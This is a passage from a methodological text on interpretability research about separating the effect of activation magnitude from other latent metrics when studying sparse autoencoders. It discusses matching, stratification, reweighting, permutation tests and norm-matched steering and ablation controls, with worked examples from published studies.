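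The value of 0.95 is less certain than its constancy, because it was measured against the ceiling for a linear model, and underestimating the ceiling inflates the share. The linear ceiling was 0.63 on the original data, whereas the exact ceiling, which Garg could also calculate, was 0.82. Using exact values and allowing nonlinear probes, the hidden state alone achieved 0.78 of the headroom before the change and 0.82 after it. A constant share also doesn't mean that the model predicted equally well on the new data. Its prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a calculation that is given the variation between studies, although part of this rise occurred because that variation had become harder to infer.

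Garg recalculated the results of four well-known probing studies, setting the floor at the score a model can reach from surface features of the input. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) predicted the locations of named places from Llama 2, Li and colleagues (2022) predicted the state of an Othello board, Marks and Tegmark (2023) predicted whether a statement is true, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) predicted a user's personal attributes. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter version. The scores are R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

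| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
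| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The floor for places uses only short strings of letters from the name. Spelling predicts a good deal about where in the world a place is, but the probes predict it much better. Within New York City, the probes are not much better than the floor, because many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers. For Othello, the floor records who placed each disc and ignores all later flips. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the board is easier to read when each square is labelled relative to the player about to move. Garg's result supports this, since a linear probe clearly beats the floor only with those labels.

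The share of headroom a probe achieves depends on the floor, just as a gain depends on its baseline. A nonlinear probe for black and white squares with 0.89 accuracy achieves 0.72 of the headroom above a floor that uses only the square's position and the move number, but 0.45 above a floor that uses information about who placed each disc. Garg recommends reporting several floors, each including the information in the one before.

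The headroom for age and education is only 0.02 to 0.03, so their shares are mostly noise, and Garg compares the raw scores instead. The conversations came from language models instructed to play users with particular attributes, so the text itself reveals those attributes, and these data can't show whether Llama 2 represents its user. Garg also set the ceiling to 1 in all four cases. This is exact for Othello, where the moves determine the board, but it makes the shares approximate in the other cases.

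When the outcome is an ablation effect, noise in its measurement lowers the ceiling. If the ceiling for the 300 latents were 1, the metric's share of the headroom would be 0.038/0.36, or 0.107, which is the squared partial correlation from earlier. But if 20% of the variance in the measured effects is sampling noise, no model can exceed an R² of 0.80, so the headroom is 0.16 and the metric's share is 0.24. Measuring each latent's effect separately on two halves of the text would provide an estimate of this ceiling.

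### What a zero increment shows

A gain of zero with a narrow interval shows that the metric adds no predictive value to the size variables for that outcome, population of latents and kind of model. This refutes a prediction claim but not a causal claim, because magnitude may be a mediator. It also doesn't show that the metric measures only size. In the study by Lim and colleagues, frequency added nothing to the other five statistics, but this doesn't mean that frequency measures crowding.

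A comparison can also give a zero result because no metric could have succeeded in it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied SAEs for a model that predicts protein structure and found no difference in interpretability between the most and least stable latents at equal activation frequency. Matching on frequency had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent has a clear meaning. The researchers then moved to less frequent latents, where a proxy measure had suggested that stability and interpretability were correlated. Choosing the range this way makes a positive result more likely, so a fair test would need new latents from the same range.

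When the sample is small, an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the metric is redundant. With 300 independent latents and a baseline R² of 0.64, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 0.009. If the latents are related closely enough to count as only 38 independent ones, the gain must be about 0.06 for the same chance of detection, which is larger than the 0.038 in the example. The researcher should therefore decide in advance what gain would be large enough to matter, and call the metric redundant only if the upper limit of the interval is below it.

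A positive control shows whether the test could have detected an improvement in prediction. Kendiukhov acknowledges having no decisive one, because biologists have no pairwise score that is known to capture causal regulation across the whole genome. In an ablation study, the researcher can easily create one by measuring each latent's ablation effect again on different documents and adding that second measurement to the size variables as if it were a metric. If the second measurement doesn't improve the prediction, either the size variables already account for everything a metric could explain or the outcome is too noisy to use.

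## Comparing latents of similar magnitude

Regression and held-out prediction both depend on a fitted model of how the outcome changes with magnitude. A claim about latents of equal magnitude can be tested more directly, and with less reliance on such a model, by comparing latents of similar magnitude but different metric scores. This comparison also shows whether the sample contains enough such latents to compare, which a regression coefficient does not.

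### Magnitude bands

The simplest method is stratification:

1. Sort the latents by magnitude and cut the list into bands.
2. In each band, subtract the mean outcome of the low-scoring latents from that of the high-scoring ones.
3. Average these differences, weighting each band by the number of latents in it.

The following figures are invented. Two SAEs each have 300 latents, split into halves by metric score. The typical activation is 1 in the small band, 2 in the medium band and 4 in the large band. Effects are mean KL divergences multiplied by 1,000.

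| Band | High-scoring latents | Low-scoring latents | Effect, low-scoring (both SAEs) | Effect, high-scoring (SAE A) | Effect, high-scoring (SAE B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Large | 80 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| All | 150 | 150 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

Overall, the high-scoring latents have much larger effects in both SAEs. In SAE A, the difference disappears within every magnitude band, so it exists only because most high-scoring latents have large activations. In SAE B, high-scoring latents still have 1.5 times the effect of low-scoring ones in each band.

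The size of the adjusted difference in SAE B depends on the weights. Weighting each band by its total number of latents gives 3.5, while weighting it by its number of high-scoring latents gives 5.0. The first figure describes the whole sample and the second describes the high-scoring half, so researchers should state which one they report.

Stratification assumes that latents in the same band have about the same magnitude, though it doesn't assume any particular relation between magnitude and effect across bands. Suppose that in SAE B's large band, the high-scoring latents had an average activation of 4.4 and the low-scoring ones 3.6. If effect grows with the square of magnitude, this difference alone would make the high-scoring latents' effects about 1.49 times as large, which would explain nearly the whole result.

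Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, a review of these techniques, cites a 1968 calculation by Cochran that five bands remove at least 90% of the bias due to one continuous variable. The rest can still produce a false result. Take the earlier case where magnitude explains the entire relation, correlating with the metric at 0.7 and with the effect at 0.8. If all three variables are normally distributed and a researcher cuts 300 latents into equal bands, the results are approximately:

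| Bands | Share of magnitude's variance left inside bands | Correlation of metric and effect inside bands | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.32 | over 99% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.12 | 53% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.05 | 14% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02 | 6% |

Stuart recommends combining matching methods with regression. Regressing on magnitude within each band would remove most of the remaining effect of magnitude, because a straight line is a better approximation over a narrow range.

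### Matching within a maximum distance

Nearest-neighbour matching replaces the bands with pairs:

1. For each high-scoring latent, find the unused low-scoring latent with the closest log magnitude.
2. Reject the pair if the two differ by more than a set limit, called a caliper.
3. Check that the matched groups have similar magnitudes.
4. Only then compare their outcomes.

Keeping the outcomes out of the first three steps prevents the researcher from choosing whichever matching gives the desired answer.

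The usual check in step 3 is the standardized mean difference, the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation in one of them. Stuart cites a rule that regression adjustment is trustworthy only if this is below 0.25 and the ratio of the groups' variances is between 0.5 and 2. The 0.25 limit is too lenient for raw KL divergence. If log magnitude has a standard deviation of 0.6, as before, a standardized difference of 0.25 means that one group's activations are typically 16% larger, which makes the effect 35% larger under the squared relation.

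A significance test is a poor check of balance, because discarding latents at random makes any difference between the groups less significant without making the groups more alike.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used matching to separate two aspects of size. They measured a latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation at a token, and asked whether dominant latents are harder to explain. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used it to rank three text examples by how strongly they activated the latent. The most dominant quarter had lower ranking accuracy, but these latents also fire more often. Zhang and Wang therefore matched each one to a less dominant latent with a similar frequency rank in the same SAE:

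| Largest allowed difference in frequency rank | Pairs kept | Standardized difference in frequency | Accuracy gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

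Frequency therefore doesn't explain the gap. The intervals overlap too much to tell whether matching widened it. The rows also cover different sets of latents, because a stricter caliper drops more of them. Dominance is a latent's frequency multiplied by its average share of activation when it fires, so pairs with equal frequency differ mainly in that share. The result is evidence that latents with a large share are slightly harder to explain, but it can't show that dominance matters apart from magnitude.

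A wide caliper is acceptable if the remaining difference in magnitude is too small to explain the result. Cho and colleagues matched word-specific latents to control latents whose mean activation was within a factor of two. They measured the change in the target word's logit, which is roughly proportional to activation, so a twofold mismatch could produce about a twofold difference. In Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the median change was −0.0024 for word-specific latents and −0.00006 for controls, a fortyfold difference. Measuring only the target word's logit is a bigger limitation, because a control latent could strongly affect other words and still show little effect.

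### Propensity scores and reweighting

Matching is difficult with several size variables. Stuart mentions a 1947 study with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, in which only 23 pairs matched exactly on six characteristics. The standard solution is to match on the propensity score, which here is the probability that a latent is high-scoring given all its size variables. The analyst estimates this probability, usually by logistic regression, matches latents on it, and checks the balance of each size variable separately. Kendiukhov used this kind of matching to compare target genes.

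Among latents with the same true propensity score, the size variables have the same distribution in both groups. Within a matched pair, one latent may still activate strongly but rarely and the other weakly but often. Matching balances the size variables across the groups rather than within each pair, and only if the estimated propensity scores are accurate enough.

Propensity scores can also serve as weights, which avoids discarding latents. To make the low-scoring group resemble the high-scoring one, the researcher gives each low-scoring latent with propensity score e a weight of

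e/(1 − e)

In the invented example, e is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three bands, so the weights are 0.25, 1 and 4. The 80, 50 and 20 low-scoring latents then count as 20, 50 and 80, which matches the high-scoring group. Their average effect rises from 4 to 10, which equals the high-scoring average in SAE A but is below the high-scoring average of 15 in SAE B.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 150 low-scoring latents have an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², of only 60. If the large band had 98 high-scoring latents and two low-scoring ones, each of those two would have a weight of 49, and the result would depend mostly on them.

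In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used reweighting to compare the sensitivity of whole SAEs. Sensitivity is how reliably a latent activates on text similar to its usual activating text. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, asked for similar passages, and recorded the share that activated the latent. In Google's SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

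Latents in wider SAEs may fire at different frequencies, so Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with frequency held constant:

1. They computed the distribution of activation frequencies in each SAE.
2. They averaged these distributions to get a common target.
3. They gave more weight to latents at frequencies that were underrepresented in their SAE relative to the target, and less to the others.
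4. They recomputed average sensitivity with these weights.

For example, if rare latents made up 40% of one SAE and 60% of another, and the target was 50%, they would get a weight of 1.25 in the first and 0.83 in the second. Sensitivity still declined with width after the reweighting.

The reweighting rules out frequency as the explanation within the range they studied, but it was a weak test. In the million-latent SAE they examined most closely, frequency and sensitivity had a correlation of only −0.06, so changing the mix of frequencies could hardly have changed average sensitivity. The reweighting also did not control for activation magnitude.

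Selection is a more serious rival explanation. Tian and colleagues first selected latents with at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, then kept those that still fired on at least 90% of their examples after the examples were shortened. The second filter removed 51% of the remaining latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest, and weights can't restore the removed latents. But the decline persisted when they varied the 90% cutoff, which makes it less likely that the filter created it.

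### Permuting the metric within bands

Splitting latents into high and low scorers discards information about the scores. A permutation test can use the scores themselves:

1. Compute a statistic, such as the average covariance of metric and outcome within bands.
2. Shuffle the scores among the latents in each band, leaving their magnitudes and outcomes in place, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

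Shuffling scores across the whole sample would test the wrong hypothesis, because it would also break the metric's relation to magnitude. A metric that merely tracked magnitude would then pass the test.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the test's false positive rate is guaranteed when the control variable is discrete and everything in a band shares one value. Magnitude is continuous, so the test is only approximately valid, and only if the distributions of scores and outcomes change little within each band. Larger samples need narrower bands because they make it possible to detect weak relations due to the remaining differences in magnitude. In the table above, ten bands gave 14% false positives with 300 latents, but they would give about 79% with 3,000.

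Very narrow bands can reduce the power to detect a real relation, so Kim and colleagues shuffle within narrow bands but compute the statistic over wider ones.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a later paper with the same main title, allow the researcher to choose the bands after seeing the magnitudes, though not the scores or outcomes. They prove that the false positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most

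4 × Σ (n − 1) × D(x) × D(y)

where the sum runs over the bands and n is the number of latents in a band. D(x) is the largest difference between the score distributions expected at any two magnitudes in the band, and D(y) is the same for outcomes. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Because the formula multiplies them, the test is valid if either the score or the outcome is nearly unrelated to magnitude within each band.

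Bands can be as small as two latents. In the earlier example of 300 latents with a partial correlation of 0.33, a test on the differences within 150 pairs would have a t of about 4.2, compared with 6.0 for the full regression. The paired test is moderately weaker, but it doesn't require specifying a curve.

The proof assumes independent observations, so near-duplicate latents can invalidate the p-value. Noise in the measured magnitudes does as much harm here as in a regression, and using narrower bands does not help.

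### When there is nothing to compare

Every method in this section needs overlap, meaning that latents with high and low scores both occur at the same magnitudes. Overlap shrinks as the metric correlates more strongly with magnitude. If the two correlate at 0.7 and are normally distributed, about 6 of the 60 largest latents in a sample of 300 will have below-median scores. At a correlation of 0.95, usually none will.

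A regression still produces an estimate in that case, but only by extrapolating. Suppose the ablation effect is exactly the square of activation and the metric is irrelevant. The low-scoring latents have activations of 1, 2 and 3, and the high-scoring ones 4, 5 and 6. A straight line fitted to the low-scoring latents predicts an average effect of 16.7 for the high-scoring ones, whose actual average is 25.7. The metric appears to add 9 units, but the whole difference comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Matching with a caliper would expose the problem by finding few or no pairs.

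Cho and colleagues found few matches when they tried to match latents on a different variable. Their word-specific latents have decoder directions close to the vector that represents the word at the model's input, and that closeness might have explained the ablation effects. They looked for other latents whose cosine similarity to the same vector was within 0.02 of the word-specific latent's. In Gemma 2 2B, the median word-specific latent had between zero and two such matches among about 16,000 latents, depending on the layer. In the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they analysed, the median was zero.

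They instead used the nearest available latents as controls, whose cosine similarities typically differed by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. In Llama's layer 1, ablating these controls lowered the word's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the word-specific latents. This difference is hard to interpret because the controls were still much less aligned with the word. The evidence from Gemma is better because 315 controls in five layers fell within the 0.02 limit. Their median effect was close to zero, so alignment alone probably doesn't explain the result in that model.

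The usual response to poor overlap is to trim the sample. *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) describes a rule that, applied to latents, drops low-scoring latents whose magnitude is below that of every high-scoring latent, and high-scoring latents whose magnitude is above that of every low-scoring one. Trimming can matter more than the choice of estimator. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from observational data with the result of an experiment. Trimming removed 32% of the observational sample and brought the simple difference between groups much closer to the experimental result.

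But trimming also changes which latents the result applies to. Suppose that SAE B's large band had no low-scoring latents. The researcher would have to drop 80 of the 150 high-scoring latents, and those 80 account for 85% of the group's total ablation effect. The remaining comparison would be sound, but it would leave out the latents that matter most to the output. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) notes that trimming leaves the estimated quantity unchanged only under further assumptions, such as that the effect is the same for everyone. It also warns that researchers may have to trim more as they add control variables.

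### What to report

A paper that matches latents should report how many are in each group before and after matching. It should also report the standardized difference and variance ratio for every size variable, including those it did not match on. Reporting results for several calipers, as Zhang and Wang do, shows whether the conclusion depends on how strict the matching was.

The paper should also describe the dropped latents by their magnitude, frequency and metric scores. A claim about high-scoring latents becomes narrower if some of them are dropped, but losing low-scoring ones does it little harm. It helps to report the difference before matching, both for all latents and for only those that could be matched. If the difference disappears when the latents without matches are removed, the change came from dropping those latents rather than from controlling for magnitude.

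## Holding magnitude fixed in the intervention

Matching relies on finding latents that happen to have similar magnitudes. An experimenter who chooses the size of each edit can instead give every latent the same perturbation norm. The norm then cannot correlate with the metric, and differences in edit size cannot cause differences in the outcome. The experimenter does not need to estimate an exponent or fit a regression, and the norm has no measurement error because the experimenter set it.

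Setting all the edits to the same norm also avoids the collider bias that can arise from comparing latents of equal natural magnitude, because it doesn't select latents by how strongly they activate. The baseline for a prediction claim must still include natural magnitude, since it can be related to the model's sensitivity even when the edits are the same size.

### Steering by the same amount

Within one layer of one model, adding α·d with a fixed α and a direction d of length one gives every edit the same norm. Comparisons between layers or models need a different unit because their hidden states differ in length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the strength to a fraction c of the hidden state's length:

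h ← h + c‖h‖·d

One study steered models towards concepts such as Paris. Steering seemed to grow steadily stronger in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters when each direction kept its original length, the coefficient was fixed, and the outcome was the probability of the target word. But the directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the length of the hidden state, with no clear relation to model size. With edits of comparable size, a stricter outcome, and the layer and strength chosen on separate concepts, the estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73).

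This is good evidence that a raw coefficient is not a common unit across models, but weaker evidence that unequal edits produced the original trend. The raw edits did not grow steadily with model size, so they could not by themselves explain a steady rise. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw edits and changed only the outcome, the slope was 0.22 and already not significant, and equalizing the edits did not reduce it. With five models, it remains unclear whether larger ones are easier to steer.

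Adding a vector also changes the length of the hidden state, by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Later layers rescale the hidden state, so they partly undo any edit that points along it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this by rotating the hidden state through an angle θ:

h(θ) = cos θ·h + sin θ·‖h‖·d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h, scaled to length one. The rotation leaves the hidden state's length unchanged, and the edit has norm 2‖h‖·sin(θ/2) for every direction. They call this a norm-matched perturbation because the hidden state keeps its norm. Other papers use the phrase for edits of equal norm, and rotation fits that meaning too. Even with size controlled this way, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones, as measured by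 KL divergence.

### Random directions of the same norm

Steering along a high-scoring latent may change the output only because any edit of that size would. The usual control is to steer along a random direction with the same norm, but the result depends on how the researcher samples that direction.

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and the model may largely ignore directions with little variation, so isotropic directions can be a weak baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states. At equal norm, these directions changed the output more than isotropic ones did.

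Earlier work had found that replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction changed the output far more than an isotropic edit of the same length, and researchers had called the SAE's errors pathological. Compared with the new baseline of covariance-matched directions, the errors generally no longer had an unusually large effect, although the results varied by layer. Latents from every type of SAE changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but only some changed it more than covariance-matched ones.

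Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved the current hidden state h towards another hidden state h′. Moving in the direction h′ − h subtracts part of h as well as adding part of h′. They instead used the difference between two unrelated hidden states, which avoids deliberately subtracting h.

Matching the covariance can fail when a few extreme tokens dominate it. If one direction holds 96.7% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, most random draws will point almost along it. The researcher should therefore exclude extreme tokens before computing the covariance.

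A random direction can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the main outcome, a measure labelled SOCIAL, by 6.58 percentage points at one steering strength. Relative to this control, steering with a probe's direction raised the outcome by 23.70 points, and steering against it lowered the outcome by 17.78. Relative to no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points, so which of the two appears to have the larger effect depends on the baseline. The study used only one random direction at each strength, and another might have raised the outcome. With 19 random directions, a latent whose effect is larger than all of theirs has a p-value of 1/20.

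### Removing the same norm with random latents

An ablation study can also hold magnitude fixed by removing other active latents with the same total norm as a control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* to test whether a model's written reasoning uses the same latents as its direct answer. They ran each question with and without the reasoning in the prompt and recorded which latents were active at the answer position. Then, in the run without the reasoning, they ablated the latents that had been active in both runs and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

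One control ablated the same number of latents, drawn at random from those active only in the direct run. This leaves open the objection that the shared latents are simply larger. The norm-matched control answers it in three steps:

1. Compute s, the vector that ablating the shared latents removes from the hidden state.
2. Take the latents active only in the direct run and add them to the control set in random order.
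3. Stop when r, the vector that the control set would remove, satisfies |‖r‖ − ‖s‖| ≤ τ‖s‖.

The tolerance τ is a fraction of the target norm, so τ = 0.1 would allow the control to remove a vector with between 90% and 110% of that norm. For small edits, a change in probability is proportional to the norm, so a mismatch of this size could not explain a severalfold difference in effect. Matching the norm of the combined vector is better than matching the sum of the activations, because the sum ignores the latents' directions. Two latents with activations of 3 and 4 have a combined norm of 5 if they are perpendicular and 7 if they point the same way, but the sum is 7 in both cases.

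These are the average falls in probability on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and GSM8K:

| Test and model | Shared latents | Latents available to controls | Fall, shared | Fall, same number | Fall, same norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 4.2 | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| LogiQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 54.9 | 45.1 | 0.512 | 0.178 | 0.110 |
| LogiQA, Qwen3 8B | 61.0 | 39.0 | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
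| LogiQA, Gemma 2 2B | 40.6 | 27.6 | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| LogiQA, Gemma 2 9B | 56.7 | 36.4 | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 8.4 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.4 | 63.6 | 0.160 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 25.8 | 30.9 | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 24.9 | 47.2 | 0.123 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

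The shared latents had the larger effect in every row. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the ablation does not explain it.

However, the norms probably did not always match. On LogiQA, every model had fewer latents available to the controls than it had shared latents, so the control could match the norm only if its latents were stronger on average. They seem to have been weaker, because ablating an equal number of the strongest latents lowered the probability by about as much as ablating the shared ones, as would happen if the two sets were largely the same.

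If the shared latents are the stronger ones, a control that matches their norm should need more latents than one that matches their number, and should usually do more damage. Yet the norm-matched control did less damage than the count-matched one in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and test. The norm each control removed would show whether the matching worked. The GSM8K results are more convincing because four of the models had more latents available than shared. In those four, the shared latents had 2.6 to 7.3 times the effect of the norm-matched control.

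When the available latents cannot reach the target, the researcher can shrink the larger edit instead. If the available latents have a combined norm of 6 and the shared ones have a norm of 10, removing 60% of the shared latents' contribution gives both edits a norm of 6. This always works and doesn't push any latent beyond its natural range.

### Removing the same variance

The amount removed also matters when a researcher deletes information from stored hidden states and trains a probe on what is left. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used this method to examine probes that predict where places are and when historical figures died. The simple baseline was static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it usually appears near.

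Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the static embeddings to the hidden states, subtracted its predictions, and trained new probes on the remainder. The subtraction removed a third or less of the hidden states' variance, but most of the probes' accuracy:

| Target | Model | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Latitude and longitude | Llama 2 7B | 0.88 for both | 0.27–0.39 |
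| Year of death | Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Year of death | Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 |

To check whether removing so much variance would damage any probe, whatever the variance contained, Barenholtz removed random directions that held the same share of it. To check whether the fitting procedure itself does the damage, he repeated it with each static vector assigned to the wrong place or person. Accuracy was almost unchanged in both cases.

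Each null partly makes up for the other's weakness. Shuffled embeddings can predict very little of the hidden states, so the shuffled null repeats the method but removes hardly any variance. The random null removes the right amount of variance, but the coordinates should still be easy to recover. Removing a third of the variance in random directions would take about 1,365 of Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, leaving about 2,700. A probe restricted to the 300 directions of greatest variance still reached an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, so the remaining dimensions should be more than enough. A stricter null would remove random directions from within those 300.

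Barenholtz also removed everything that an item's country or century could predict. For historical figures, this removed less than 4% of the variance but lowered the probe's R² to 0.01 or less, so the amount of variance removed doesn't reliably indicate how much accuracy is lost. A new probe trained on the remainder could still partly order places within their own country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama 2. Removing what else the static embeddings predicted lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equal amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The hidden states and the embeddings therefore share mostly information about country or century, plus some about the order of places within countries.

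These experiments alter the data given to a probe but never run the model on altered hidden states, so they test what information a probe can extract without testing whether the model uses it.

### Measuring the effect at several strengths

A researcher can also fix the effect and measure the size of the edit needed to produce it, instead of fixing the size and measuring the effect. If the effect is an increasing function of m·s, where m is the norm of the edit and s is the sensitivity along its direction, the norm needed to reach a given effect is proportional to 1/s. This holds whether the effect grows with the norm, its square or some other power.

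Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Look Before You Steer* to test whether the arrangement of an SAE's decoder directions predicts how easily its latents steer a model. They steered each latent at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents with closer neighbours tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the logarithm of the required strength was −0.288 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B.

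The coarse range of strengths limits what this design can show. In the 2B model, 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression explained almost none of the variation in required strength. The threshold was never reached by 12 other latents in that model, or by 46% of latents in a deeper layer of the 9B model. Dropping these latents selects on the outcome, so they should stay in the analysis with their required strength recorded as above 20. Khan and colleagues did not test whether neighbour density predicts more than a latent's natural activation does.

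Thresholds can reveal small differences between directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared edits along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender with edits along mixtures of two such directions. They summarized the difference by an exponent p, which is 2 if mixing makes no difference. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs an edit larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

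The average p was 2.42 for concept directions, which makes the edit about 6% larger. It was 2.05 for directions made by averaging differences between randomly paired hidden states, which makes the edit about 1% larger. These random directions were a strict control because they were built the same way as the concept directions, but without a shared concept.

A full curve also shows differences that can't be seen at a single strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering when the same model acts as a tool-using agent. Researchers often summarize such comparisons by dividing the effect in one setting by the effect in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on strength, and in one Qwen2.5 7B experiment it ranged from 10.05 to 0.835. All five experiments that Pinto examined this way had ratios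 both above and below one.

The ratio depends on both the height of the curve and its midpoint, the strength that produces half the maximum effect. In agent use, the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in the Llama experiment and fell from 33.0 to 20.6 in the Qwen experiment, yet the ratios at one chosen strength in each were 1.00 and 1.04. Two latents compared at a single strength could likewise look equally effective even if their curves had different heights and midpoints.

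Very strong steering can also reduce the effect it is meant to produce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Such a decline can mislead an automatic curve fit. In one of Pinto's experiments, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37.1, which implied that the agent needed 20.4 more units of strength than chat did. But the response first crossed one half at a strength that implied the agent needed 3.6 fewer units than chat. Pinto excluded this experiment from the main results.

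Researchers can also fix the effect and compare side effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts each steering method to reach the same average concept score, then compares how much the methods damage the model's general language ability.

### Measuring at the same token

The experimenter can also fix where the edit takes place. The usual choice is the token where a latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so a given latent began as the same direction in each. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the strongest-firing token was the same in any two of the SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. Picking at random from the tokens where each latent fires would have given 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, because longer text has more tokens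 where a latent's activation could peak.

The same problem occurs in SAEs that Noël did not train. He matched latents by their decoder directions in 15 pairs of Google's SAEs, and the chosen token was the same in both SAEs for between 30% and 48% of the matched latents.

A study that compares SAEs at their own preferred tokens will attribute some of the difference between tokens to the SAEs. Noël measured this by the share of the variance in ablation effects that came from the SAEs disagreeing about particular latents. He then measured the same latents again, using the same tokens for all six SAEs:

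| Model | Latents | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means that the disagreement was too small to distinguish from zero, since the method sets negative estimates to zero.

These figures cover only the latents that passed the earlier filter, which requires at least one token where all six SAEs fire. Before this selection, the disagreement at each SAE's own tokens was 18.4% in Gemma 2 2B and 24.8% in Gemma 3 1B, so the selection lowered disagreement more than measuring at shared tokens did. The selection doesn't explain the difference between the two columns, since both cover the same latents, but the near-zero figures may not hold for the latents it removed.

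Noël's choice of shared tokens also affected the result in one model. He preferred tokens where even the SAE with the weakest activation fired strongly, which may have made the edits more similar in size as well as in position. With a rule that only required every SAE to fire, the disagreement stayed at 0.0% in Gemma 2 2B but was 6.3% in Gemma 3 1B, about half the original 11.9%. Sharing a token does not by itself equalize the perturbation norm, so a researcher who wants to isolate direction has to fix both the token and the norm.

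### Equal size and natural strength

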